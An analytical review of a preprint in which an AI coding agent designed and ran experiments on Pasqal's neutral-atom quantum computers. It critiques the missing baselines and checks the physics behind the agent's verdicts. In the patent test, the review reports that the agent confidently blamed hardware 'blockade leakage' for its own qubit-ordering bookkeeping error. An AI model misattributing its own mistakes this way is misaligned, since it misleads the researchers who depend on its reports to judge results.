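The hidden rule about filling the traps supports his point about documentation, and so does Pasqal's page on emulators. The page gives the limit of emu-mps as 60 to 80 qubits in one place and as about 40 or 100, depending on the geometry, in another. A specialist will see that the limit depends on the problem, but an agent might use the first number it reads. IBM is working on this too. Its *Qiskit MCP Servers* describes open-source connectors that let AI assistants use IBM's quantum services and search its documentation.

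### What the preprint leaves out

The largest gap is that Dalyac and colleagues did not test Claude Code without the six skills, using the same prompts and access to Pasqal's software. Without that comparison, the skills might be essential, or they might mainly save time. Claude Code can read documentation and write Python by itself, and the models may well have seen Pulser code in training because Pulser has been public since 2021.

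The researchers also report no repeat runs. A language model can respond differently to the same prompt, so one campaign per task can't show how often the agent would succeed. Repeating the tests fairly would take some care because the workflow retains what the researchers tell it. If the agent had already learned to look for the right order parameter, the repeat would be a different test.

The preprint names two models but doesn't compare them or say which one did what. It also doesn't give the number of tokens (the units of text by which AI companies usually charge) or their cost. A laboratory therefore can't tell whether a cheaper model would be good enough, or how the cost of a task with 43 exchanges compares with the cost of a specialist's time.

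Dalyac and colleagues also don't link to the skills, and Pasqal doesn't appear to have released them. Physicists at Harvard, by contrast, share their skills in a repository, where each one comes with instructions for the agent and a description for people. If outsiders could read Pasqal's instructions, they could see how much physics the team had written into them beforehand. If the skills contain detailed advice on choosing registers and pulses, for example, then some of the judgment that the preprint credits to the agent came from Pasqal's physicists.

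Another group could still run part of the missing comparison by giving Claude Code the same opening prompts without the skills and counting how many corrections it needs. The preprint includes the opening prompts for all three tests, and the tests used standard Pasqal Cloud accounts, which external users can also get.

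## Could it turn physics papers into experiments?

In both of its physics tests, the agent started from a published paper and obtained usable data from the QPU. The first paper described an experiment that had already worked on another machine, and the agent needed only three messages from the researchers. The second paper was pure theory, and that test took 43 exchanges, partly because the agent had chosen a quantity that can't identify the pattern it was looking for.

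### Ordered patterns in a chain of atoms

Dalyac and colleagues began with an experiment from Harvard. In *Quantum Kibble-Zurek mechanism and critical dynamics on a programmable Rydberg simulator* (2018; published in *Nature* in 2019), Keesling, Omran and colleagues swept the detuning of a laser shining on a row of 51 rubidium atoms and measured the regular patterns of excited atoms that formed.

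In the Z2 pattern every second atom is excited, in Z3 every third, and in Z4 every fourth. The number is also how many versions of the pattern there are. A Z2 chain can have its excited atoms on the odd or the even sites, and a Z3 chain has three such choices.

At a positive detuning, the blockade radius $R_b$ determines which pattern forms. The chain can fill every second site if $R_b$ reaches an atom's direct neighbours but not its second neighbours, and only every third site if it reaches both. The Z3 pattern, which fills every third site, therefore requires a blockade radius of more than about twice the spacing $a$. The agent took a range of 2.16 to 2.43 for $R_b/a$ from the Harvard study.

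### Why FC1 can't make the Z3 pattern

The researchers knew that FC1 could make the Z2 pattern but not Z3, and they asked for Z3 anyway to see whether the agent would notice. Their prompt made the problem easier to notice, because it told the agent to adapt the protocol to FC1's limits and to document anything it couldn't reproduce faithfully.

The agent concluded that Z3 was out of reach, and the arithmetic supports it. Atoms on FC1 can't be closer than 5 µm, the distance at which two neighbours interact at 8.8 MHz. With the spacing at its minimum, the only way to raise $R_b/a$ is to weaken the drive, and the sixth power in the interaction makes this very expensive:

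$$\frac{\Omega}{2\pi} = 8.8\ \text{MHz}\times\left(\frac{a}{R_b}\right)^6 = \frac{8.8\ \text{MHz}}{2.16^6} \approx 0.087\ \text{MHz}$$

Even at 0.087 MHz, the most favourable end of the range, one Rabi period (a full cycle of excitation and return) takes 11.5 µs, but a program on FC1 can last at most 6 µs. At $R_b/a = 2.43$, one period would take 23 µs.

FC1 misses by more than a factor of two, because the detuning has to change slowly compared with the Rabi period. In the slowest Z3 sweep that Keesling and colleagues list for $R_b/a = 2.16$, the detuning rises by 8 MHz in 1.7 µs. If their drive was 2 MHz, as in the same laboratory's 2017 experiment, FC1's drive would be 23 times weaker and the equivalent sweep would take 40 µs. Even the equivalent of their fastest sweep would take about 9 µs on FC1.

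The Harvard machine had the advantage of closer atoms and stronger interactions between them. *Probing many-body dynamics on a 51-atom quantum simulator* reports the Z3 pattern with atoms only 3.57 µm apart. The Harvard team also used a higher Rydberg level, 70 instead of Pasqal's 60, which makes the atoms interact more strongly. They measured 24 MHz between atoms 5.74 µm apart, whereas FC1's atoms would interact at just under 4 MHz at that distance.

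One of the reasons given for the verdict is wrong, though. According to the preprint, the sequence is too short for either one Rabi period or "the nearest-neighbour interaction time". But weakening the drive doesn't change the interaction between nearest neighbours, which is still 8.8 MHz. That corresponds to a time of about 0.11 µs, and the sequence is more than fifty times as long. Second neighbours, 10 µm apart, interact 64 times more weakly, and their interaction time of 7.3 µs doesn't fit. The preprint probably should have referred to second neighbours, since the Z3 pattern depends on them blocking each other.

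It isn't clear whether the agent made this slip or the researchers introduced it when they summarised its answer. The slip doesn't affect the conclusion, because the Rabi period alone rules out Z3. Dalyac and colleagues write directly afterwards that the agent's observations fit their intuition very well, and they may have overlooked the faulty reason more easily because the conclusion was correct.

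### The Z2 pattern on two machines

The agent had also worked out that Z2 was possible. At a spacing of 5 µm and full drive, $R_b/a$ is 1.28, so the blockade covers only direct neighbours. After 1 µs to turn on the drive, the slowest Z2 sweep in the Harvard study changes the detuning by 10 MHz in 2.9 µs, which leaves about 2 µs to turn the drive off.

Relative to the drive, the interaction between neighbouring atoms is weaker on FC1 than in the Harvard experiment. It is 4.4 times as strong as the drive on FC1, compared with almost 16 times at $R_b/a = 1.58$, the lowest value Keesling and colleagues list for their Z2 sweeps. That should still be enough for the Z2 pattern, because in the textbook version of this model, where only direct neighbours interact, the pattern can form once the interaction exceeds twice the drive.

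Before the run, the agent's noisy emulation predicted that noise would leave 80% of the signal and that the order would reach 71% of its ideal value. The two figures are consistent if a noiseless sweep would reach only about 89% of the ideal value.

The observable came from the Harvard study. It measures how strongly the states of two atoms depend on each other when they are $r$ sites apart:

$$G(r) = \frac{1}{N_r}\sum_{\text{pairs }(i,j)} \big(p_{ij} - p_i\,p_j\big)$$

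The sum runs over the $N_r$ pairs of atoms at distance $r$. Here $p_i$ is the fraction of shots in which atom $i$ is excited, and $p_{ij}$ is the fraction in which atoms $i$ and $j$ are both excited. Suppose every shot gives a perfect Z2 pattern, with the excited atoms on the odd sites in half the shots and on the even sites in the other half. Each atom is then excited in half the shots. Two atoms an even number of sites apart are always in the same state, so $G = \tfrac12 - \tfrac14 = +\tfrac14$. Two atoms an odd number of sites apart are never excited together, so $G = 0 - \tfrac14 = -\tfrac14$.

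If the atoms were independent, $G$ would be zero at every distance. A real chain lies between independence and perfect alternation, with stretches of perfect alternation separated by faults where two neighbours are in the same state. $G$ still alternates in sign, but its magnitude shrinks with distance $r$, roughly as $e^{-r/\xi}$. The correlation length $\xi$ shows how far the order typically extends.

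The agent first planned an open chain, like the one in the Harvard experiment. Atoms at the ends of a chain have only one neighbour and behave differently, so Keesling and colleagues left out eight sites at each end and analysed the middle 35. The Pasqal researchers suggested bending the chain into a ring, which has no ends, so that every atom could be included in the analysis. The agent worked out that 56 atoms would fit on FC1 and 96 on SA1. Both numbers are even, as they must be for the alternating pattern to continue around the ring without a fault.

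Dalyac and colleagues report a correlation length of 4.2 sites on both machines, from 2,000 shots on FC1 and 1,000 on SA1. Pasqal limits a job to 500 shots, so the agent had to split the work into at least six jobs. For the Harvard data, which the researchers read off the published graph, they report 3.9 sites. They write that the three curves agree to within statistical error at all 20 distances.

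Two Pasqal machines seem to have produced the same kind of order as the Harvard machine, with stretches of similar length. The closeness of the correlation lengths, 4.2 and 3.9 sites, is weaker evidence than it appears, because the length depends on the speed of the sweep, the strength of the interaction and the noise in each machine. A somewhat slower sweep at Harvard would have given a longer correlation length. Agreement at the largest distances also adds little, because with a correlation length of about four sites, the signal at 12 sites is down to about 6% of its starting strength and all three curves are close to zero.

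### What the 2019 study was really about

Keesling and colleagues formed the pattern as a starting point. Their main result was about how the size of the ordered stretches depends on the sweep's speed.

When the detuning reaches the critical point between disorder and order, the atoms respond more and more slowly. At any finite speed they eventually fall behind, and separate parts of the chain settle on different versions of the pattern. The faults between those parts then remain. This is the quantum Kibble-Zurek mechanism, and it predicts a power law for the correlation length:

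$$\xi \propto s^{-\mu}, \qquad \mu = \frac{\nu}{1+\nu z}$$

Here $s$ is the sweep speed, and $\nu$ and $z$ are two numbers shared by all phase transitions of the same type. Both are 1 for the Z2 transition in a chain, so $\mu$ should be 0.5, and halving the speed should lengthen the ordered stretches by 41%. A simpler "mean-field" theory, which replaces an atom's neighbours with their average effect, gives $\mu = 1/3$ and a gain of 26%. Keesling and colleagues measured $0.50 \pm 0.03$, which clearly favours 0.5 over 1/3.

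They then studied the Z3 transition, whose nature theorists had debated for decades, and found an exponent of about 0.38. The review *Many-Body Physics with Rydberg Atoms* (2026) also cites the study for its test of the Kibble-Zurek mechanism and lists later experiments that extended the work to near-critical scaling and two dimensions.

For the Pasqal test, Dalyac and colleagues describe one fully ordered state per machine and no series of sweep speeds, so they have no value for $\mu$. They are open about this in the caption to their graph, which refers to the "saturated ordered-phase correlator", but a reader who sees only that the agent reproduced the 2019 experiment could easily assume that it measured $\mu$ too.

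The agent wasn't asked for the scaling study, so leaving it out isn't a failure. FC1 could probably have attempted one for Z2, because the speeds in the Harvard study span a factor of about four, the slowest sweep fits into the 6 µs limit, and the agent had already extracted the speeds from the paper. A few more rounds of jobs would have made this a much more demanding reproduction, since the agent would have had to match a number, not just produce a similar curve.

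### Who did what in the first test

The agent read the paper, extracted the protocol and fetched FC1's current limits. It worked out which patterns were possible, ran the emulation, calculated the ring sizes and handled the jobs. The researchers redirected it to Z2, asked for better use of the available space, proposed the ring and pointed out the second machine. Dalyac and colleagues say that the steps that improved the science came from the researcher.

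They count three human messages in this test and report that QPU jobs were running in less than an hour. The opening prompt and later suggestions contain more than three instructions, so either some messages included several instructions or they counted only the messages up to the first jobs.

The speed is impressive, but this was a favourable case. The published paper contained the observable, the sweep settings and the expected answer, so the agent didn't have to decide what would count as success. It did have to recognise what would transfer to FC1 and carry it out.

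### Three phases on a triangular lattice

The second test left more to the agent. In *Order-by-disorder and emergent Kosterlitz-Thouless phase in triangular Rydberg array*, Guo, Hu and Li (2023) used quantum Monte Carlo, a method based on random sampling, to calculate how atoms on a triangular lattice arrange themselves. They proposed no specific program for a QPU. The researchers testing the agent asked it to judge whether FC1 could prepare and observe each phase in the paper, and to write a full specification for every phase it considered feasible or marginal.

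On a triangular lattice, neighboring sites can't all be in opposite states as they are in the chain, because if two corners of a triangle are opposite, the third has to match one of them. Physicists call this frustration. The lattice instead divides into three interlocking sublattices, A, B and C, and every small triangle has one corner in each.

As the detuning rises, the atoms pass through three ordered phases. At 1/3 filling one sublattice is excited, and at 2/3 filling two are. At 1/2 filling, a huge number of arrangements would share the lowest energy if the drive were zero, and nothing would favour a regular one. The drive adds quantum fluctuations that favour certain ordered arrangements, which is why the effect is called "order by disorder". *Observing the space- and time-dependent growth of correlations* (2017) gives the sublattice fillings in this phase as $\lambda$, $1-\lambda$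 and $1/2$, with $\lambda$ different from 1/2. Their average is always 1/2.

Scholl, Schuler and colleagues (2020) had already observed the 1/3 and 2/3 phases on triangular arrays of up to 147 atoms, in *Programmable quantum simulation of 2D antiferromagnets with hundreds of Rydberg atoms*, so preparing either phase on FC1 would not have been a discovery. Guo and colleagues cite that experiment but describe the order-by-disorder phase at 1/2 filling as still out of reach for experiments with Rydberg atoms, so only that phase offered a chance of something new.

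### How the detuning limit produced the verdicts

The theory specifies each phase by the ratio $\delta/\Omega$. FC1's detuning can't exceed 10 MHz, so a high ratio requires a weak drive, which is slow. The verdicts below come from a division, and the last two numerical columns come from FC1's limits of 10 MHz, 2 MHz and 6 µs.

| Phase | $\delta/\Omega$ used | Strongest possible drive | Rabi periods in 6 µs | Agent's verdict |
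|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 filling | 1.22 | 2 MHz | 12 | feasible |
| 1/2 filling | 9.5 | 1.05 MHz | 6.3 | marginal |
| 2/3 filling | 17.8 | 0.56 MHz | 3.4 | infeasible |

How slowly the detuning changes matters a great deal on this lattice. The smaller the energy gap between the lowest state and the next, the more slowly the detuning has to change to keep the atoms in the lowest state. According to Scholl and colleagues, the gap at the transition shrinks exponentially with the number of atoms, $N$, on a triangular lattice, but only as $1/\sqrt{N}$ on a square one.

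Dalyac and colleagues say the verdicts show a firm grasp of the hardware, but the verdict on 2/3 filling is weaker than they suggest. Guo and colleagues give 17.8 as the upper edge of the ordered region. The 2/3 phase lies below it, between about 9.5 and 17.8. In the middle of that range, FC1 could use a drive of about 0.73 MHz and fit 4.4 Rabi periods into a program. That is still very tight, so using a value from there might not have changed the verdict.

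Counting neighbours explains where the phases lie. Let $V$ be the interaction between two neighbouring excited atoms. In the 1/3 pattern, every unexcited atom has three excited neighbours, so exciting it takes an energy of $3V$. In the 2/3 pattern it has six, so exciting it takes $6V$. The 2/3 pattern should therefore have the lowest energy when the detuning $\delta$ is between $3V$ and $6V$. Guo and colleagues set $R_b/a$ to 1.2, which makes $V$ three times the drive $\Omega$. The rule then gives a range of 9 to 18 for $\delta/\Omega$, close to their 9.5 to 17.8.

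If the atoms are 6.4 µm apart instead, $R_b/a$ is 1.0 at full drive and $V$ is only 2 MHz. The 2/3 phase should then lie between about 6 and 12 MHz, and FC1 can reach much of that range at full drive. Guo and colleagues also ran their calculation at $R_b/a = 1.0$ and found the same phases. Scholl and colleagues produced the 2/3 pattern with an interaction of 1.95 MHz and sweeps of about 6 µs, which are almost exactly the values FC1 would have.

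This estimate is rough because the order is more fragile when the interaction is weaker relative to the drive, and FC1 may be noisier than the machine that Scholl and colleagues used. But it suggests that "infeasible" was too strong and that the case was worth emulating. Dalyac and colleagues mention in their comments that changing the blockade ratio could bring the higher phases within reach. In its published reasoning, the agent keeps the theory paper's ratio fixed and considers only a weaker drive.

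### Why the density can't identify the pattern

The researchers then told the agent to write and test programs for the viable phases, so it had to decide what to calculate from the bitstrings. They write that the agent kept only two of the four observables in the theory paper, the structure factor and the mean magnetisation.

The mean magnetisation is the average over all atoms, with each excited atom counted as +1 and each unexcited atom as −1. If a fraction $\bar n$ of the atoms is excited, it equals $2\bar n - 1$, so it gives the same information as the density of excited atoms and does not show where they are.

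The order parameter in the theory paper does depend on position. It assigns each atom an arrow that points in one of three directions, 120° apart, according to its sublattice, and adds up the arrows of the excited atoms. In complex numbers this is

$$m = \frac{3}{N}\sum_j n_j\, e^{i\mathbf Q\cdot\mathbf r_j} = n_A + n_B\,e^{2\pi i/3} + n_C\,e^{4\pi i/3}$$

where $n_j$ is 1 if atom $j$ is excited and 0 if not, $\mathbf r_j$ is the atom's position, $\mathbf Q$ is a fixed vector that produces the three directions, and $n_A$, $n_B$ and $n_C$ are the excited fractions of the sublattices. Three equal arrows 120° apart cancel out:

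$$1 + e^{2\pi i/3} + e^{4\pi i/3} = 0$$

For example, three atoms might be excited in a patch of nine that has three on each sublattice. If all three excited atoms are on sublattice A, then $m = 1$. If one is on each sublattice, then $m = \tfrac13(1 + e^{2\pi i/3} + e^{4\pi i/3}) = 0$. The density of excited atoms is 1/3 in both cases.

| Excited atoms in the patch | Density | Mean magnetisation | $\lvert m\rvert$ |
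|---|---|---|---|
| three, all on A | 1/3 | −1/3 | 1 |
| three, one on each sublattice | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |
| six, all of A and B | 2/3 | +1/3 | 1 |

The density is still useful because it can distinguish the 1/3 phase from the 2/3 phase. $|m|$ alone can't, since it is the same in the first and last rows. The direction of $m$ can also distinguish them. According to *Deconfined quantum criticality on a triangular Rydberg array* (2025), $m$ points at 0°, 120° or 240° in the 1/3 phase and at 60°, 180° or 300° in the 2/3 phase. Guo and colleagues found that the density stays near 1/3 in the 1/3 phase as the detuning rises, so such a plateau is another hint of order, though not proof.

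### How serious was the error?

Dalyac and colleagues describe the mistake as a tendency to solve the nearest manageable sub-task at the expense of the physics, with the agent picking the observable that was easiest to compute. They add that the pipeline ran smoothly and the data looked plausible, so only someone who knew the field could see that the quantity was wrong. The plausible data is the more worrying part, because a failed job produces an error message, while a magnetisation of −1/3 is exactly what the 1/3 phase should give.

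The agent did keep the structure factor, however, and they accept that this is an appropriate diagnostic. It is closely related to the order parameter. Putting the two definitions in the theory paper together gives

$$S(\mathbf Q) = \frac{N}{9}\,\big\langle |m|^2\big\rangle$$

For 49 atoms, the structure factor is about 5.4 for a perfect pattern and about 0.2 for atoms excited at random with a density of 1/3, so the agent had already chosen one quantity that separates order from disorder. It left out $m$, which would allow a direct comparison with the published curve, and it did not study how the results change with array size. The abstract's phrase "an inadequate observable" fairly describes the magnetisation but makes the agent's whole selection sound worse than it was.

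The error was also easy to fix. The QPU records which atoms are excited, whatever the user intends to calculate, and all of these quantities come from the same bitstrings. If a researcher notices the problem while the data still exist, the agent can repeat the analysis. Correcting an unsuitable choice of array would require new QPU time.

With the researchers' guidance, the agent identified $m$ as the right quantity. It also had to take the magnitude $|m|$ in each shot before averaging, because the excited atoms may be on sublattice A in one shot and on B in the next. If the three sublattices are equally common, $m$ averages to zero over all shots, even if every shot is perfectly ordered.

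### What the QPU measured

The researchers had the agent design a comparison of two diamond-shaped arrays, one with 49 atoms (7 × 7) and one with 100 (10 × 10). These side lengths let the pattern of excited atoms start and end on the same sublattice. In a row of seven, for example, the first, fourth and seventh atoms can be excited.

The array size matters because disorder doesn't give exactly zero on a small array. If atoms are excited at random with a density of 1/3, the arrows rarely cancel perfectly, and $|m|$ is typically around $\sqrt{2/N}$, or 0.20 for 49 atoms and 0.14 for 100. Scholl and colleagues saw a similar effect on square arrays, where the order parameter was about $1/\sqrt N$ before any order had formed. This background shrinks as the array grows, while real order should persist, so comparing two sizes is a minimal test for order. Guo and colleagues extrapolated from lattices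 with sides of 3 to 18 atoms.

The agent ran both arrays on FC1, with 300 shots per point. The drive stayed at full strength while the detuning rose over 4 µs. Dalyac and colleagues write that the data clearly display the 1/3 plateau, but with only about half the amplitude that the theory predicts. Having too few shots can't explain a gap that large, because 300 shots should determine the average to within a few hundredths at worst.

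They attribute the shortfall to the small arrays, to atoms that left the lowest-energy state during the ramp, and to hardware noise. All three are plausible, since the theoretical curve is for an infinite lattice in its lowest-energy state, and no 4 µs ramp on 49 atoms would match it. But they don't say how much each cause contributes. A noiseless emulation of the same array and ramp would separate the effect of noise from the other two. The agent's workflow routinely produces such a run, but the published graph includes only the noisy version.

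A shortfall isn't unusual in this kind of experiment. On a triangular array of 75 atoms, Scholl and colleagues' measurements agreed well with their simulations for the first 5 µs of the sweep. After that, the measured order levelled off below the prediction, even when the simulations included the known imperfections. They did not settle on a cause.

Dalyac and colleagues also contradict themselves when describing the result. They write in the text that the excited sublattice varies from shot to shot, but in the graph's caption they write that the edge of the array "pins" a single sublattice. The caption's description is plausible for these arrays because one sublattice occupies all four corners, where atoms have fewer neighbours and are easier to excite. The average of $|m|$ is valid either way, but if the edge determines the pattern, some of the order may come from the edge rather than the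 interior, which is another reason to use larger arrays. The researchers plot the order parameter for the "bulk", which should reduce the problem, but they don't specify how many atoms they left out.

### Three messages and 43 exchanges

In the second test, the agent read the theory paper, identified the phases, translated the ratios into FC1's units, wrote the programs and ran them. The researchers had to notice that something was missing, then supply the correct observable and the idea of comparing different sizes. Those two additions determined whether the data could support the claim.

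Dalyac and colleagues attribute the 43 exchanges in the second test to the agent's tendency to avoid the core physics. The first test took only three messages, but the second task was also more open-ended, with three phases to assess and no experimental protocol to copy. They don't publish the conversation or sort the exchanges by type, so some of the 43 may have been routine approvals or requests for a better graph. A count of corrections alone would better measure how much expertise the agent needed.

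## Could it turn a patent into a working algorithm?

The agent turned a Pasqal patent application into a program that coloured 75 graphs of up to 80 points on FC1. The program used as many colours as a standard classical method on all ten graphs with 20 points, but one or two more on each of the largest graphs. Dalyac and colleagues made no comparison that could show whether the QPU helped. The agent also blamed the hardware for an error in its own bookkeeping.

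### Colours, independent sets and the blockade

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and links between some pairs of them. Colouring it means giving every vertex a colour so that no two linked vertices share one. The smallest number of colours needed is the graph's chromatic number, $\chi$. *BBQ-mIS* (Vercellino, Vitali and colleagues, 2026) mentions planning communication networks as one use of graph colouring. If the vertices are radio transmitters and the links join transmitters close enough to interfere, the colours are frequencies and $\chi$ is the number of frequencies the network needs.

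An independent set is a set of vertices with no links between them. All vertices of one colour form such a set, so a colouring with $k$ colours divides the vertices $V$ into $k$ independent sets:

$$V = S_1 \cup S_2 \cup \dots \cup S_k, \qquad k \ge \chi$$

The transmitter network is also a unit-disk graph, in which two points on a plane are linked if they are closer than a fixed distance. Atoms under a laser form the same kind of graph, with the blockade radius $R_b$ as the distance. The blockade stops the laser from exciting two atoms within this distance of each other, so ideally the excited atoms form an independent set, as *Quantum Sampling Algorithms, Phase Transitions, and Computational Complexity* (2021) explains. The hardware can't enforce a whole colouring in this way, according to *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Branch-and-Price Method for the Vertex Coloring Problem* (2025). Software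 has to assemble the colouring from the independent sets that the hardware supplies.

The blockade weakens gradually with distance. Dalyac and colleagues give a blockade radius of 10 µm for this test, which implies a drive of only 0.14 MHz. At that strength, a lone atom takes 3.6 µs of the 6 µs that FC1 allows to become excited. Two atoms 5 µm apart would both be excited in fewer than one shot in a thousand, but at 10 µm the calculated chance reaches about 56% under a constant laser at the atoms' own frequency. A random graph will often contain linked pairs close to that limit, so some shots will break the rule even on a perfect machine.

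### The method in the patent

The patent application, *A method for estimating the chromatic number of a graph* (2024), describes what the preprint calls a project-and-expel algorithm. It starts with one atom per vertex, all in the ground state, and works in rounds:

1. A laser pulse at the atoms' own frequency drives them into a superposition of independent sets.
2. A measurement picks out one of these sets.
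3. The atoms in that set all get the same new colour.
4. The machine expels them, and the next round starts with the atoms that remain.

The procedure ends when no atoms are left. The number of rounds is the number of colours used. Since the colouring is valid, this number can't be lower than $\chi$, but it can easily be higher.

In a path of four atoms, 1–2–3–4, each atom is linked only to its neighbours. Two colours are enough, one for atoms 1 and 3 and one for atoms 2 and 4. But if the first measurement gives {1, 4}, atoms 2 and 3 remain, and they need different colours because they are linked, which brings the total to three. Choosing the largest set in every round wouldn't prevent this, because {1, 4} is as large as {1, 3}.

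The pulse can also return sets that are smaller than they could be. If $k$ atoms all block each other, they share a single excitation and respond $\sqrt{k}$ times faster than a lone atom. A pulse just long enough to excite a lone atom takes a group of four through a full cycle and leaves all four in the ground state. None of them gets a colour in that round, although one could have.

Software can correct this by adding vertices to the set until no more will fit. Vercellino and colleagues explain that this is safe because enlarging a set used in a best possible colouring only takes vertices away from the other colours, so the number of colours can't rise. The preprint doesn't mention such a step in the agent's program.

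### What the agent changed

The agent moved the expulsion into software because FC1 can't perform it between rounds. The machine rebuilds the register for every shot, so a user can't send a second pulse to the atoms that survive a measurement. The agent's program instead reads the measured set, removes those vertices from its copy of the graph, and submits a new job with atoms only at the remaining vertices.

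All the jobs for a graph belong to one open batch, which keeps the QPU reserved between rounds. They also share one trap layout, which saves time because every new layout needs calibration, as Pasqal's *Register Layouts & Mappable Registers* explains. The researchers hadn't specified either feature, and the agent arrived at the design through repeated exchanges with them. Pasqal's documentation describes both features, so this was sensible use of the documentation more than invention.

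Removing a set in software has an advantage over the original method, where the choice can't be undone once the machine has physically expelled the set. The agent's program can take 200 shots of the same graph and choose among the results. It uses a beam search, which keeps three partial colourings and reports the best one at the end. On the four-atom path, the three could start with {1, 3}, {2, 4} and {1, 4}. The first two would need two colours in total, and the third would need three. Dalyac and colleagues don't explain how the program decides which three to keep.

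If a shot contains two linked atoms, an ordinary computer corrects it. The preprint gives no details of this step either. The simplest version would drop one of the two atoms and leave it for a later round.

The extra choice takes a lot of machine time. A colouring with six colours needs 200 shots in the first round and up to 600 in each of the other five, for a total of up to 3,200. The idealised procedure needs six measurements. At the minimum rate in Pasqal's data sheet, one shot every four seconds, 3,200 shots take about three and a half hours.

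Late rounds ran into the cloud service's rule that atoms must fill a minimum share of the traps. If atoms may fill only half the traps, a layout for 80 atoms has at least 160, so a round with five atoms left would fill about 3%. Pulser's *Device* has a setting for this minimum, but it defaults to zero, so an agent reading a device description that omits the value would conclude that there is no minimum. Dalyac and colleagues don't describe how the agent got around this. Vercellino and colleagues suggest finishing small remainders on an ordinary computer. If the agent did the same, part of each colouring didn't come from the QPU.

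This single test can't establish that agents can mine patents as readily as papers, although the preprint presents it as evidence that they can. The test was also favourable to the agent. The opening prompt already described the core of the method as an "iterative IS-peeling decomposition" (IS stands for independent set), and Vercellino and colleagues had presented the same decomposition for Rydberg atoms at a 2023 conference, with code based on Pulser. Claude may therefore have been able to write much of the program without the patent. A stronger test would use a patent whose method appears in no paper, and a prompt that doesn't summarise the method.

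### How good were the colourings?

The researchers tested random unit-disk graphs of eight sizes, from 15 to 80 atoms. For comparison, they used DSATUR, a classical method, which needed four or five colours on every graph.

| Graphs | Extra colours on the QPU, compared with DSATUR |
|---|---|
| 20 atoms (ten graphs) | none on any graph |
| 80 atoms | 1.44 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.50 |
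| all 75 graphs | 0.84 on average, never more than 2 |

An average of 0.84 over 75 graphs means 63 extra colours in total. Ten of the results were exact, so the other 65 graphs needed almost one extra colour each on average. The QPU version didn't match DSATUR on any of the largest graphs, which had 80 atoms. The excess on those graphs could only be 0, 1 or 2, and its mean of 1.44 and standard deviation of 0.50 rule out any zeros. Nine graphs, five with one extra colour and four with two, would give these figures. For a radio network, 1.44 extra colours would mean about a third more frequencies.

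Dalyac and colleagues call DSATUR's answer the "classical optimum", but in general DSATUR is a heuristic, a quick rule that usually gives a good answer without guaranteeing the best one. It colours one vertex at a time, choosing the vertex whose neighbours already have the greatest number of different colours and giving it the first colour that none of them has. If DSATUR used more colours than necessary on some graph, the QPU's result was further above the true optimum than reported. An exact search built on the same rule also exists, and the researchers may have used it, though they don't mention it.

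A quick check could have shown whether DSATUR's colour counts were the true minimum. Vertices that are all linked to one another each need a different colour, so a graph with a group of five such vertices needs at least five colours. An ordinary computer can quickly find the largest such group in a unit-disk graph if it knows the positions of the points. If the group's size equals DSATUR's count, DSATUR found the true minimum. Any correction would probably be small, because these graphs are small and sparse.

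### Did the quantum computer contribute?

A laptop can colour these graphs in a fraction of a second, so they don't require a QPU. No known graph-colouring method is fast on every large graph, but DSATUR takes about 6,400 steps for 80 vertices. Unit-disk graphs are also easier than most. Dalyac (2025), in *Benchmarking optimisation problems with neutral atoms*, concluded that classical methods can exploit their local structure to find optimal independent sets quickly. He considered about a thousand atoms and a thousand shots per second a necessary step towards showing a quantum advantage. FC1 has up to 100 qubits, and its guaranteed shot rate is 4,000 times lower than the rate he specified.

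The preprint contains no claim of an advantage, as its aim was to test whether the agent could implement the method. The results don't show whether the QPU's bitstrings were any better than random ones, because the beam search and the repair step can colour a graph without a quantum computer. If the program received random bitstrings, the repair step would remove the conflicts from each one and leave an independent set. The beam search would then choose among 200 such sets per branch, and the program would still end with a valid colouring, so a valid colouring isn't evidence that the blockade did anything useful.

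Dalyac and colleagues report no run in which random or classical sampling replaced the QPU. To make this comparison, an ordinary computer would go through the vertices in random order for each branch and round, add each one that has no link to those already chosen, and repeat this 200 times. The rest of the program would stay the same. If this version needed as few colours as the QPU version, the QPU would have served only as a slow source of random numbers. If it needed clearly more, the blockade would explain some of the difference. The test would take minutes and no QPU time, but outsiders would have to guess at the graphs because the preprint gives their density as 0.35 without defining density.

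The company has made such comparisons before. Pasqal (2023) compared an earlier hybrid colouring method with versions of the same framework that used other solvers, including simulated annealing, a classical search method. In *Decrypting Pasqal recent research on solving optimization problems* (2025), Dalyac, Henriet and Jurczak wrote that "what ultimately matters is systematic benchmarking". Quantum Computing Report covered a Pasqal study that called for rigorous tests against the classical solvers that companies actually use.

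Emulations by Vercellino and colleagues suggest that the search around the quantum step matters a great deal. They coloured 120 unit-disk graphs of 10 to 15 vertices and checked the results with Gurobi, an exact classical solver. Simple peeling, which removes the most frequently measured independent set in each round, used more colours than necessary on 38 of the graphs, and in the worst case used nine instead of five. They kept the same emulated quantum step but saved the other measured sets as alternatives and used branch and bound, a search that abandons a partial colouring once it can't beat the best one found so far. This gave the minimum number of colours on all 120 graphs.

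So three candidates may be too few for 80-atom graphs, and that may account for more of the extra colours than hardware noise does. The exact results at 20 atoms may also owe more to the beam search than to the QPU. Running the agent's program with one, three and ten candidates on the same graphs would show how much the search contributes.

### The false hardware diagnosis

At one point, an unexpectedly large share of the shots contained linked atoms that were both excited. The agent confidently attributed this to substantial blockade leakage, in which the QPU excites atoms that should have blocked each other. In fact, the atoms' coordinates and the bitstring digits were in different orders, so the program assigned the measurements to the wrong vertices. The researchers discovered this by checking how the raw shots mapped onto the graph.

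The four-atom path shows the effect. Suppose the atoms are at (0, 0), (6, 7), (5, 15) and (8, 23), in micrometres, with links between atoms less than 10 µm apart. Atom 3 is slightly further left than atom 2. Pasqal's *RegisterLayout* states that Pulser always sorts traps from left to right, so the trap order is 1, 3, 2, 4. If the digits follow that order and the program reads them as 1, 2, 3, 4, it swaps atoms 2 and 3:

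| Atoms actually excited | Digits in trap order | Atoms the program reads | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 3}, valid | 1100 | {1, 2} | invalid |
| {2, 4}, valid | 0011 | {3, 4} | invalid |
| {1, 4}, valid | 1001 | {1, 4} | valid |
| {1, 2}, invalid | 1010 | {1, 3} | valid |

Two of the three largest valid sets look like blockade failures, and a real failure looks valid.

The preprint doesn't identify the step that mixed up the orders, but Pasqal's software could have caused the error in several ways. If a user creates a register from a list of coordinates, the software numbers the atoms in the order of the list, not from left to right. With a mappable register, a job also can't skip qubit names, so once atoms 1 and 3 are gone, atoms 2 and 4 become the first and second qubits of the next job. A program that still takes the first digit to mean atom 1 will be wrong from the second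 round on.

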